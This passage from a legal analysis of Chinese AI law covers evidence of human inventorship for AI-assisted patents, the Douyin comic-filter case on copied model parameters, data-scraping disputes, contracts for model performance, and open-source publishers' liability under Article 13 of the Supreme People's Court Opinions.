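|---|---|---|
| Before using the model | A dated note of the problem, the suspected mechanism and earlier failures | The chemist had the idea before seeing any output |
| Using the model | User, model version, complete prompts, uploaded data and all output | Who set the technical direction, and what the model added |
| Choosing candidates | The rejected candidates, with reasons | The chemist used judgment and did not just follow a ranking |
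| Experiments | Laboratory notebooks, failed tests, and each change with the name of the person who proposed it | A person solved a problem that the output had left open |
| Working with partners | Messages, minutes, shared drafts and a contract on inventorship and ownership | Which side brought which idea, and when |

The note written before the first prompt is the easiest of these records to make and perhaps the most valuable. After seeing a good answer, people easily come to believe they had already been thinking along the same lines. A note that a colleague countersigned the day before is much more convincing than a recollection three years later.

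Honest records may also show that a company should not apply for a patent. If the log contains only Rao's one-line request, adding a hypothesis to it afterwards would be fabrication. The employer would do better to have a chemist work on the molecule's weaknesses and then consider patenting what that chemist adds.

### Who can challenge the named inventor

An omitted inventor can sue, as Guo did, and does not have to wait for the patent to be granted. The right to be named is a personal right, so a claim for recognition probably does not expire, although the usual three-year limit applies to a claim for money. Colleagues can also dispute the inclusion of a manager who contributed nothing.

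Who counts as the inventor often affects who gets paid, even when it doesn't affect who owns the invention. Employers own most inventions that their employees make at work, but they must reward the inventors. Without an agreement or a company policy, the minimum is 4,000 yuan (about 560 dollars) for an invention patent. Eagle IP also cites a statute on the commercial use of research, under which the reward is at least half the net income from selling or licensing the invention, or at least 5 percent of the yearly operating profit for three to five years if the employer uses it itself. An employer might try to avoid the reward by arguing that the AI did the inventive work, but if that argument succeeded, the employer could lose the patent under the exclusion.

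Competitors have no right to be named as inventors, but anyone can send CNIPA observations on a published application or ask it to declare a patent invalid after grant. According to Eagle IP, leaving out an inventor is not in itself a ground for invalidity. Leaving one out in bad faith may be, because the implementing regulations require applicants to act in good faith. Naming a person who did nothing, to hide that a model made the invention, looks like a clearer breach of that requirement.

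The exclusion is harder to apply in this procedure. The regulations contain a closed list of grounds for invalidity, which does not include the lack of a human contribution. The Opinions cannot extend the list, so a challenger would have to rely on good faith or argue that the result is not an "invention" under the Patent Law. A court that reviews CNIPA's decision will have to say which provision supports the exclusion.

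Proof is the larger problem. Guo knew what had happened and had the messages to show it, but when a company leaves out a model, there is no omitted person to complain. Competitors seldom see the prompts, and the disclosure duty in Article 12 applies to developers accused of copyright infringement, not to patent owners. CNIPA's checks do not solve this problem. Wilson Gunn's *Developments to the Chinese Patent Examination Guidelines* explains that patent firms must now verify applicants' identity information, so that nobody attributes an invention to an automated system. This can expose a made-up name, but Rao would pass the check with an identity card.

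The exclusion will therefore mostly affect applicants who, like Thaler, openly say that an AI made the invention, or whose records are disclosed in a dispute with an employee or partner. In September 2026, ip fray expected future litigation to test how much human contribution the courts require.

### AI in drafting and in arguments to the examiner

In October 2026, Chen, a practitioner at the Chinese firm Liu Shen & Associates, discussed the use of AI in inventing together with its use in drafting patent applications. The two are hard to separate. If a patent attorney uses a model to improve the wording, the inventor stays the same. But drafting tools also propose variations, such as other materials, wider temperature ranges or further uses, and an attorney who wants broad protection has good reason to accept them. If a variation becomes a separate claim, the company may be unable to name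 anyone who contributed to it. The attorney should mark such additions in the draft and ask the inventors whether they had considered them, whether they work and who will test them.

Applicants have also tried to use AI answers as evidence. MLex's *China rejects AI-backed inventive-step arguments in patent prosecution* reports that CNIPA refused an application whose owner had relied on a chatbot's answer to show an inventive step. China Intellectual Property News (中国知识产权报) reported in August 2026 that the invention was a method of preparing tungsten-zirconium alloy samples for examination under a microscope. CNIPA chose the case as one of its typical re-examination and invalidity cases for 2025.

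The legal test for obviousness depends on what an ordinary practitioner knew on the filing date, which for this application was in 2020. The applicant's idea has some appeal, because a method may not be obvious if a chatbot trained on most of the technical literature does not suggest it. But a later chatbot may have been trained on information the practitioner did not have, its answer may omit something every specialist knows, and that answer can change with the wording of the question. An examiner could just as easily prompt a chatbot until it produced the invention, and applicants would have good reason to object.

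## A copied AI model: protection for parameters and data without a patent

Patents protect methods, so they are of little use to a company whose competitor has copied the structure and trained parameters of a finished model. The first Chinese ruling on such copying concerned a filter that turns faces into comic characters.

### The comic filter

On 15 June 2020 the video app Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, introduced a filter that redraws a user's face as a comic character in real time. Fifty days later the company Yiruike added a "girl comic" filter with nearly the same results to its camera app, B612. Douyin's operator sued for more than 5 million yuan (about 700,000 dollars) and won in Beijing's Chaoyang district court. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the appeal court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025.

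A chapter by Zhao Gang and Pu Kejie in the law firm Zhong Lun's (中伦) *人工智能3.0* describes how Douyin built the model. The team first settled on a style meant to be lifelike and attractive. Illustrators then drew comic versions of more than 50,000 photographs of real people. The team used these pairs to train a modified version of CycleGAN, a published type of neural network that converts pictures from one style to another. It repeatedly adjusted the structure, the parameters and the pairs, and illustrators repaired by hand the flaws that the model could not correct. Someone who copies the finished parameters does not have to make the drawings or train the model.

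### How the court established copying

Technical experts compared the two filters' pictures and then the models themselves. Given the same photograph, the two filters produced similar comics, while other companies' filters produced clearly different ones. This made it harder to argue that all comic filters produce similar pictures. The two filters' pictures also shared flaws, which are good evidence of copying because nobody adds flaws intentionally.

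The experts compared the models' structure, the data in their convolutional layers, their resolution and their activation functions, which determine how strongly each unit responds to its input. They found only small differences, which slightly affected the pictures. Douyin's model also differed clearly from other networks of its type, so the experts thought it unlikely that two teams had independently produced such similar designs.

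A matching resolution or activation function is weak evidence of copying because many developers choose the same ones, but matching parameters are strong evidence. Training usually starts from random numbers, and a layer with 64 pattern detectors can hold them in 64! (about 10^89) different orders without changing the model's output. Two teams working separately are very unlikely to arrive at the same order unless both started from the same published parameters, so an expert should also compare the two models with any public model they may both derive from.

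Yiruike replied that an outside company had developed its filter independently. According to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing party committee's office for law-based governance, the court told Yiruike that it had to prove this, but it never produced adequate records of the design, training or tuning. Because Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model and the two models were so alike, the court found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's structure and parameters directly.

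Courts reason similarly about ordinary software. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* includes a Sichuan case in which the claimant could not obtain the defendant's source code. The court may presume that two programs are substantially similar if the information they display while running is highly consistent and the defendant cannot explain why.

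### Why copyright and trade secret law did not decide the case

Douyin claimed copyright in the comic pictures, not in the model. The district court found no creation in the legal sense at any stage of the work. It treated commissioning the drawings as collecting data and training the model as making a tool. When a user switched on the filter, their face allowed only one or very few results, so the picture did not express anyone's ideas or personality. This is consistent with Li v. Liu, because Li had revised his prompts and settings, while a Douyin user only pointed a camera.

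Neither side appealed on copyright, so the appeal court left open whether a model can count as software under copyright law. Zhao and Pu think the structure has some chance, because engineers define it in code much as programmers write a program. They use the equation y = ax + b to show why parameters are harder to protect. In ordinary software a programmer chooses a and b, but in machine learning people choose the form of the equation and the computer fits a and b to the data. Copyright protects human expression, so the case for protecting the fitted numbers is weaker. Protection for the structure alone would not have helped Douyin much, because it had adapted a published network and had spent heavily on what went into the parameters.

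Douyin did not claim a trade secret, and Zhao and Pu consider this prudent. There was no evidence that Yiruike had bribed an employee or broken into Douyin's computers. The experts said that a technician could extract and decrypt the model, which was the most likely explanation of how Yiruike got it. Trade secret law generally allows such reverse engineering (analysing an openly obtained product), so Yiruike would have had a strong defence.

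Unfair competition law here forbids a result that trade secret law might have allowed. The two can be reconciled if reverse engineering entitles a competitor only to learn how a product works and then build its own. The court found that Yiruike put Douyin's own parameters into a competing product. A competitor who studied the extracted model, hired illustrators and trained a new network should be in a much better position.

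### What a claimant has to prove

The court relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. Because the article is general, the judges first checked that neither the intellectual property statutes nor the Law's more specific prohibitions covered the conduct. They also confirmed that the two companies competed directly. The rest of the claim has four steps.

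1. **Investment.** The claimant shows what it spent on this particular model. Douyin could point to the drawings, the training and the repeated adjustments. Contracts with illustrators, computing bills and saved versions of the model would all help.
2. **Competitive advantage.** The model must have brought the company something, such as users, income or a technical lead. Zhao and Pu stress that a popular product is not enough, because the court tied the advantage to the actual development work and to what the model could do.
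3. **Copying.** The claimant shows that the defendant could have obtained the model and that the two are nearly identical. The defendant then has to prove independent development. Using another company's trained structure and parameters without permission breaches the ethics of the industry.
4. **Harm to competition.** The court asked whether one filter could replace the other. Both reached similar users through phone apps, so Yiruike was drawing users away from Douyin. The judges also considered the wider market, where fewer companies would pay for training if they could simply copy.

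According to the summary of the appeal ruling in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, copying saved Yiruike time and money and quickly eroded Douyin's lead. The Supreme People's Court published that selection of cases exactly a year before the Opinions.

Douyin received 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan for expenses. The total, about 224,000 dollars, was less than a third of what it had demanded. The district court dismissed its other claims, including its request for an order to stop the infringement.

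Yiruike also argued that Douyin deserved no protection because it had obtained the training photographs unlawfully. The district court thought this irrelevant. The appeal judges said Yiruike had not shown that the photographs were directly connected with the choice of structure and parameters. That reasoning is not very convincing for the parameters, which came from training on those photographs. A better answer is that Douyin's wrongdoing would not make Yiruike's copying lawful, and that the people in the photographs could bring their own claims. Zhao and Pu still warn that a developer that used unlawfully obtained data may find it harder to obtain an injunction or damages.

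The Beijing casebook cautions judges against using Article 2 as a catch-all for new technologies. It accepts similarities that come from public techniques, lawful improvements or products with substantially different functions. The ruling also helps little against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The new model may behave like the old one, but its parameters will be different, so the comparison that decided Douyin's case would not show copying.

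### Scraped and shared data

Courts have used the same law to protect collections of data. In a case that became the Supreme People's Court's Guiding Case 262, a media company copied more than 50,000 short videos, along with users' comments, from a competing platform and showed them in its own app. It argued that users had made the videos and that they were short and cheap to produce. The Beijing courts held that the platform had a separate interest in the collection, which it had built at its own expense. They awarded the platform 5 million yuan, partly because the media company refused to hand over its viewing and income figures.

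The Han Kun lawyers say the central test in scraping cases is "substantial substitution", meaning whether the scraper's service replaces the one that supplied the data. They cite a Shenzhen ruling about a company that used AI to scrape trading data from a platform for simulated share dealing. The company then offered its members a "clone" service that automatically placed real orders. The court awarded 19.5 million yuan (about 2.7 million dollars).

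According to China IP Law Update, a Shanghai court held that the operator of a combined payment service gains no competitive interest in data that merely passes through its system, unless the operator has improved the data or added value to it.

A Beijing company recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and released 200 of them under an open licence. A Shanghai company offered those 200 hours for download on its own site, and the Beijing company sued, saying this was a way to attract members. The Beijing Internet Court rejected the copyright claim because the selection and arrangement of the recordings were not original. The trade secret claim failed because the Beijing company had published the recordings itself.

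The owner won under Article 2 instead. The court treated compliance with the open licence as an important measure of business ethics and found that the Shanghai company had used the data without permission. It also accepted the data set's government registration certificate as preliminary evidence that the owner held the data and had collected it lawfully, though a defendant may rebut this. The court awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan for expenses, and the appeal court upheld the award.

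After these disputes arose, lawmakers revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in 2025. Article 13 now prohibits businesses from using improper means, such as getting around technical protections, to obtain and use data that others lawfully hold. If a scraper bypassed a login or an access limit, the claimant no longer has to rely on general business ethics. The article might also cover a model that a competitor has decrypted, if a court accepts that parameters are data. For openly accessible pages, the claimant will probably still need to prove substitution.

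### What the Opinions add on data

Article 16 of the Opinions concerns the use of data, which the People's Court Daily connects with model training. A claimant must still rely on a statute, and the preamble to the Opinions names the Data Security Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

Under Article 2 of the Opinions, courts are to explore ways of protecting new kinds of rights and interests, and to restrain unfair competition that uses AI. This supports the approach in the Douyin and speech-data cases. But the article also calls for equal opportunities to develop and use AI, and for equal protection of small and medium-sized businesses. A small developer could cite that passage against a large platform that refuses all access to public data. Judges have to weigh both aims, and the article gives neither priority.

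Article 6, which covers training on public personal information, does not protect a scraper from competitors' claims. A developer who collects public profiles from a social network may comply with Article 6 and still compete unfairly with the network, for example by building a copy of its search service.

### When a model misses its promised performance

Article 15 deals with the performance of technology contracts, and the main rules for these are in the Civil Code. Under a development contract, one side pays for research whose result is uncertain. If the project fails because of technical difficulties that nobody could overcome, the parties divide the loss as they agreed, or reasonably if they agreed nothing. Under a technical service contract, the provider must solve a defined problem to the agreed standard and may lose its fee if it does not. For a mixed contract, the Supreme People's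 Court looks at the part the parties mainly dispute, as a case in its 2025 report shows.

Suppose a parcel company, Lanhe, pays a developer, Beiqu, 2 million yuan for a model that reads handwritten addresses with 98 percent accuracy. The model scores 98.5 percent in Beiqu's office but only 91 percent in Lanhe's depots, where the light is poor and many labels are creased.

If the contract specified 98 percent in the depots, Beiqu has missed the target and must normally repair the model, reduce the price or pay damages. If the contract gave only the number, the judge has to interpret that figure in light of the contract's purpose. Beiqu probably knew that Lanhe sorts parcels in depots, so an office test would be a poor measure. Lanhe's case would be weaker if it had promised sample photographs from the depots and sent clean scans instead.

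Beiqu might argue that no developer could have reached 98 percent on creased labels. Under a development contract, that defence could lead to the parties sharing the loss, but Beiqu would need records of what it tried and an expert to confirm that the difficulty was real. It should also have warned Lanhe as soon as it saw the problem, because a party that stays silent is liable for the additional loss. Under Article 2 of the Opinions, courts should help create an environment that tolerates failure. This may encourage judges to accept honest failure in research, but it does not excuse a developer that promised a result it had never tested.

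The parties should agree on the size of the test as well as the required accuracy. A model that is 98 percent accurate will score 97.4 percent or less on a random sample of 500 labels about one time in five. On 5,000 labels, a score that low would be very unlikely. The contract should also say who chooses the labels, who decides the correct answers and which version of the model is tested.

The next update can erase the disputed version. In the first article of their series on AI disputes, the Han Kun lawyers note that electronic evidence is easily lost in the AI industry and that many of the industry's contracts send disputes to arbitration. The revised Arbitration Law, in force since 1 March 2026, strengthens the rules on preserving evidence and allows orders requiring or forbidding certain conduct, both before and during arbitration. Lanhe could ask a court to order Beiqu to keep the disputed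 version and its test logs.

### Choosing a form of protection

A company can combine several forms of protection for the same system, since each covers a different part of it.

| Protection | What it covers | What the owner must disclose | What the owner must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | A technical method or system that uses the algorithm, even if a competitor develops it independently | The invention, to the public, in enough detail for a practitioner to carry it out | That the competitor uses every feature of a claim or an equivalent |
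| Copyright in code | The program as written, but not the method behind it | Nothing to the public; code or other evidence of similarity in court | Ownership, access and substantial similarity |
| Trade secret | Algorithms, parameters, data and know-how that are not publicly known | Nothing to the public; the exact secret in court, under confidentiality | Secrecy, commercial value, protective measures, and improper acquisition, disclosure or use |
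| Unfair competition | Investment in a trained model or a collection of data | Nothing to the public; development records and material for comparison in court | Investment, advantage, copying or other unfair use, and harm to competition |

Trade secret claims can bring much larger sums than Douyin received, especially against former employees. China IP Law Update describes a dispute over software for selecting industrial compressors and the data it used. Employees had secretly set up a competing company, and the Supreme People's Court awarded more than 166 million yuan (about 23 million dollars). In a separate case about a protein purification method, the court held that a complete process can be secret even if some of its steps are publicly known. An AI company could make the same argument about a model assembled from published components, if it can identify the combination it kept secret.

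A company that keeps its model on its own servers can usually rely on trade secret law, because a competitor would have to break in or persuade an employee to leak the file. Once the model is inside a phone app, reverse engineering becomes a serious risk, and a claim under unfair competition law may be better. Encrypting the file would then help under Article 13, since a competitor would have to get around a technical protection. The developer could also train the model to respond oddly to one secret test picture. If a competitor's filter responded the same way, the competitor would find it hard to explain the filter as independent work.

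## Free open-source code used in an infringing system

Some developers give their code away, and other companies build products from it. A business that wants to sell an image service can start with a free framework such as PyTorch, which handles the calculations inside a neural network, and an open base model. It can then train the model further with a free tool and add small modules that sharpen pictures or filter prompts. It may write only the website and payment system itself. An Ranran reports that generative AI developers depend heavily on open-source base models, frameworks, training tools, data-processing tools and middleware (programs that connect other programs).

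Volunteers maintain much of this software. Bartsch, Lother and colleagues note in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* that even TensorFlow and scikit-learn, two widely used packages, depend on volunteers who keep contributing code.

Open-source programmers seldom know who uses their code. Under Article 1169 of the Civil Code, anyone who helps another person commit a tort is jointly liable, and the victim can demand the full sum from any jointly liable party. A rights holder could therefore argue that a programmer who wrote 300 lines of an image service's code had helped the service infringe. The programmer would probably win for lack of fault, but only after paying for a defence. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University says the Opinions relieve publishers, contributors and the managers of open-source communities of such worries.

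### The general rule

Article 13 contains a general rule and a narrower exemption. Under the general rule, courts must consider the type of open-source licence, the specific restrictions on rights, the safety and compliance measures, and the degree of disclosure. They must then give the developer or provider who published the software (the publisher) an "appropriate" exemption, which presumably can mean a smaller share of the liability or none. Courts weigh the same factors for people who later modify or redistribute the software.

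The Opinions do not explain how each factor affects the result. A publisher who tested the software and described its weaknesses has been more careful than one who did neither. The relevance of the licence type is less obvious. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the code, while the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. Neither licence has much to do with whether a picture infringes copyright. A specific restriction could matter more, because a company that uses the code to copy other people's characters when the licence forbids it can hardly blame the publisher.

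Zhao Jingwu thinks the general rule in substance recognises the legal effect of open-source licences. Chinese courts had already taken these licences seriously, but disagreed about the consequences of a breach. *未履行开源许可证义务的专有软件不受法律保护*, by the Han Kun lawyers Duan Zhichao, Lu Xuezhen and Jiang Hainan (2023), describes a case in which the Nanjing Intermediate Court dismissed a software company's copyright claim because the company had used GPL code without releasing its own source code. It was the first court to accept this defence. In a later dispute over gateway software, the Supreme People's Court held that a developer's breach of the GPL does not by itself defeat its copyright claim against someone else.

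### The exemption and its conditions

A court may find that the publisher is not liable at all if four conditions are met:

1. The publisher provided the software free of charge and as open source.
2. The software consists of some of the code modules needed to develop AI software.
3. The publisher publicly explained what the module does and its safety risks.
4. Someone else's use of the module led to the infringement.

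The Opinions do not define "open source", and *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, notes considerable disagreement about what the term means for AI. The fourth condition rules out infringements in the module itself. For example, a publisher who copied a competitor's code, or put pictures of Ultraman on the download page, infringed before anyone else used the module.

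Zhao Jingwu calls the exemption a statutory case of non-liability. That overstates it, because the Opinions are not a statute and the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. That discretion is useful if someone shares an Ultraman LoRA for free, explains truthfully that it draws Ultraman and warns that the pictures will infringe. A court could find that such an add-on is not needed to develop AI software, but it could also use its discretion to refuse the exemption.

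According to An, the drafters explain in their commentary that they set a lower duty of care for free publishers than for commercial ones because free publishers do not profit from licensing and generally have little control over how others use their modules. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave much the same reasons on state television and added that open code helps others develop AI further.

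These are good reasons for a low duty of care, but they do not fully explain why publishers need a separate exemption, because under Article 3 a publisher who was not at fault normally owes nothing anyway. Cheng Zijiao defends the exemption in the Beijing News, arguing that indiscriminately strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies. That is probably true, but ordinary fault liability already avoids most of the danger.

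The exemption adds a set of steps that a publisher can take in advance. Under Article 13, a warning also counts in the author's favour, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it can make fault easier to prove by showing that the author foresaw the harm.

### An invented dispute: Shao's module

Suppose a programmer named Shao writes a module that keeps a character looking the same across several pictures. It extracts features from a reference picture and passes them to an image model together with the prompt. Shao publishes the code for free under the MIT licence. On the download page, Shao explains how the module works, warns that using a reference picture of someone else's character will probably produce infringing copies, and advises services to check what their customers upload.

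A company called Tangli builds the module into a paid service for party invitations without checking anything. Customers upload pictures of Ultraman, and the service returns hundreds of Ultraman invitations. The rights holder sues both Tangli and Shao.

Shao meets all four conditions, so a court would probably apply the exemption. Tangli cannot rely on it, because it sold a service and published no module. The court would judge Tangli by the factors in Article 12. Shao's warning would make Tangli's position worse, since a company that had read it could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the infringement.

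**If Tangli paid for the module**, Shao did not provide it free of charge and loses the exemption. The general rule still applies, and the fee does not prove that Shao was careless. But it weakens the drafters' argument about profit, and a court may expect a programmer who sells to an invitation service to think about what the service's customers will upload.

It is less clear how Article 13 applies when the code is free but the publisher earns money in other ways, as Alibaba does by giving away models and selling cloud computing. The drafters' reason concerns profit from licensing, which suggests that other income does not matter. The EU's AI Act, which *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) compares with American and Chinese approaches, is stricter. Its recitals withhold the Act's open-source exceptions from components that the supplier monetises through support or related services.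 Article 13 has no comparable limit, and it does not address a publisher who charges companies but lets hobbyists use the same code for free.

**If Shao published no warning**, the exemption fails even if the MIT licence disclaims all liability. The disclaimer does not explain the risks, and it binds only people who accept the licence, which the owner of Ultraman never did. But losing the exemption does not make Shao liable, because the rights holder would still have to prove fault. Tangli had little need for a warning that using a picture of Ultraman would produce more pictures of the character. A missing warning would matter more if the module had a hidden defect, such as storing one customer's pictures and mixing them into another's.

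Zhao Jingwu assumes that the publisher must explain the risks beforehand. This is sensible, because a warning that Shao added after the lawsuit could not have influenced Tangli. But Article 13 does not specify when the publisher must give the explanation, and it is unclear whether a new warning would protect Shao if a company kept using an old copy.

**If Shao published a complete model with its weights** (its trained parameters), it is unclear whether the exemption applies. The exemption covers "some of the code modules", and weights are not code in the usual sense. Article 2 of the Opinions mentions open and closed models, so the drafters could have written "models" in the exemption too if they had meant to include them. On the other hand, An counts base models among the software that AI developers depend on, and someone who gives away a model has no more control over later users than someone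 who gives away a module.

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats openness component by component, because a developer can open some parts of an AI system and keep others closed. A court could likewise exempt the code that runs the model and consider the weights separately. If the model draws Ultraman from his name alone, Shao's choice of training pictures probably contributed to the infringement, which is then hard to attribute only to someone else's use. If the model draws him only when a customer uploads his picture, the case is much closer to that of the module. The general rule suits complete models better than the exemption does, because it lets the court take these differences into account.

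### If the company that used the code cannot pay

If Tangli closes before the judgment, the rights holder could sue its customers, but each made only a few invitations, and some may have a private-use defence. If the court also exempts Shao, the rights holder may recover nothing.

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi objects to this kind of special treatment. Choi argues that the belief that open-source developers should be immune resembles charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that let charities escape liability for harm they caused. American courts once used it to protect hospitals from patients' claims but largely abandoned it during the twentieth century. On this argument, whether someone gave the code away should not determine who bears the loss.

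Choi is right that generosity does not excuse carelessness. But if Shao was careful, the rights holder would have had no claim for damages even without Article 13. The exemption matters only if Shao was at fault, for instance by omitting a simple check that similar modules include. Even then, liability would not guarantee compensation, because a volunteer may be no better able to pay than a company that has closed.

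The objection is stronger when a rich company gives software away and a tiny firm uses it, because exempting the company leaves the rights holder with no claim against the only defendant with money. If a publisher benefits commercially from its free software, a judge could reasonably consider the adjudication committee's remark in the People's Court Daily that profit brings responsibility before exempting it.

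Because the exemption is discretionary, judges can avoid the worst results by refusing it to a publisher who knew that people used a module mainly to infringe, or who left out an easy safeguard. Zhao Jingwu's view that publishers must still take reasonable care is consistent with this. But the more closely judges examine a publisher's conduct, the less certainty the four conditions provide. The People's Court Daily wrote that the rule gives open-source innovation clear expectations, which will be true only if courts normally grant the exemption when the conditions are met.

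Article 13 also refers to tort liability as a whole, without separating damages from orders to stop. The owner of Ultraman may care less about money than about getting a faulty module changed. A court that reads the exemption broadly would refuse to order that change, although Chinese law normally allows such orders without proof of fault. The drafters' reasons mostly support limiting the exemption to damages, since a publisher can usually correct its own download page with little effort, even though it cannot recall copies others have taken.

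### What a publisher should document

In *最高院出台新规*, an article on the business site Huxiu, the lawyer You Yunting (游云庭, 2026) checked the licences of four leading Chinese open models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 had short licences with general disclaimers. Qwen3.8-27B used the longer Apache 2.0 licence, whose three liability clauses also serve only to protect the developer. None of the four licences explained the model's purpose or mentioned risks such as invented answers, infringing output or deepfakes.

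You Yunting attributes this partly to habits from ordinary software and partly to competition, because a short licence gets through a customer's legal review quickly, and predicts that the companies will soon update their terms. The article may make their position look worse than it is, because it considers only the licences. Article 13 requires a public explanation but does not specify where it must appear. Models on Hugging Face often have a separate page, called a model card, that describes their uses and limitations, and a court should read that page as well as the licence.

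The article recommends that the terms identify the licence and cover at least the following:

- core functions, intended purpose and known technical limits
- possible safety and legal risks
- restricted and prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis or military use
- advice for companies that deploy the software, and a channel for reporting faults
- conditions for passing the software on, and a disclaimer

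Most of this is sensible, but adding prohibited uses to the licence has a drawback. Under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, a licence that excludes a field of use is not open source, so a judge who followed that definition could find the first condition unmet. But under the general rule, courts are to consider restrictions, which suggests the drafters did not mean to disqualify every licence that contains one. A cautious publisher can keep a standard licence unchanged and put warnings and recommended limits in a separate document.

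The warning should be specific, because "use at your own risk" would not inform Tangli of the module's particular risks. Shao could state that the module copies a character's features from the uploaded picture without checking who owns the picture, and that in a test 92 of 100 uploads of well-known characters produced recognisable copies.

A publisher who relies on the exemption will probably have to prove that its conditions are met. Shao should therefore keep every version of the code with the licence, price and warning that accompanied it, preferably with a trusted timestamp. If users report a new risk, Shao should record the report, update the warning and note the affected versions.

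Other people may republish the code without the warning, because the MIT licence requires them to keep the copyright notice and the licence text but not a separate document about risks. Shao cannot prevent this, but should keep the original page online and save dated copies, so that a court can see what Tangli could have read when it downloaded the module.
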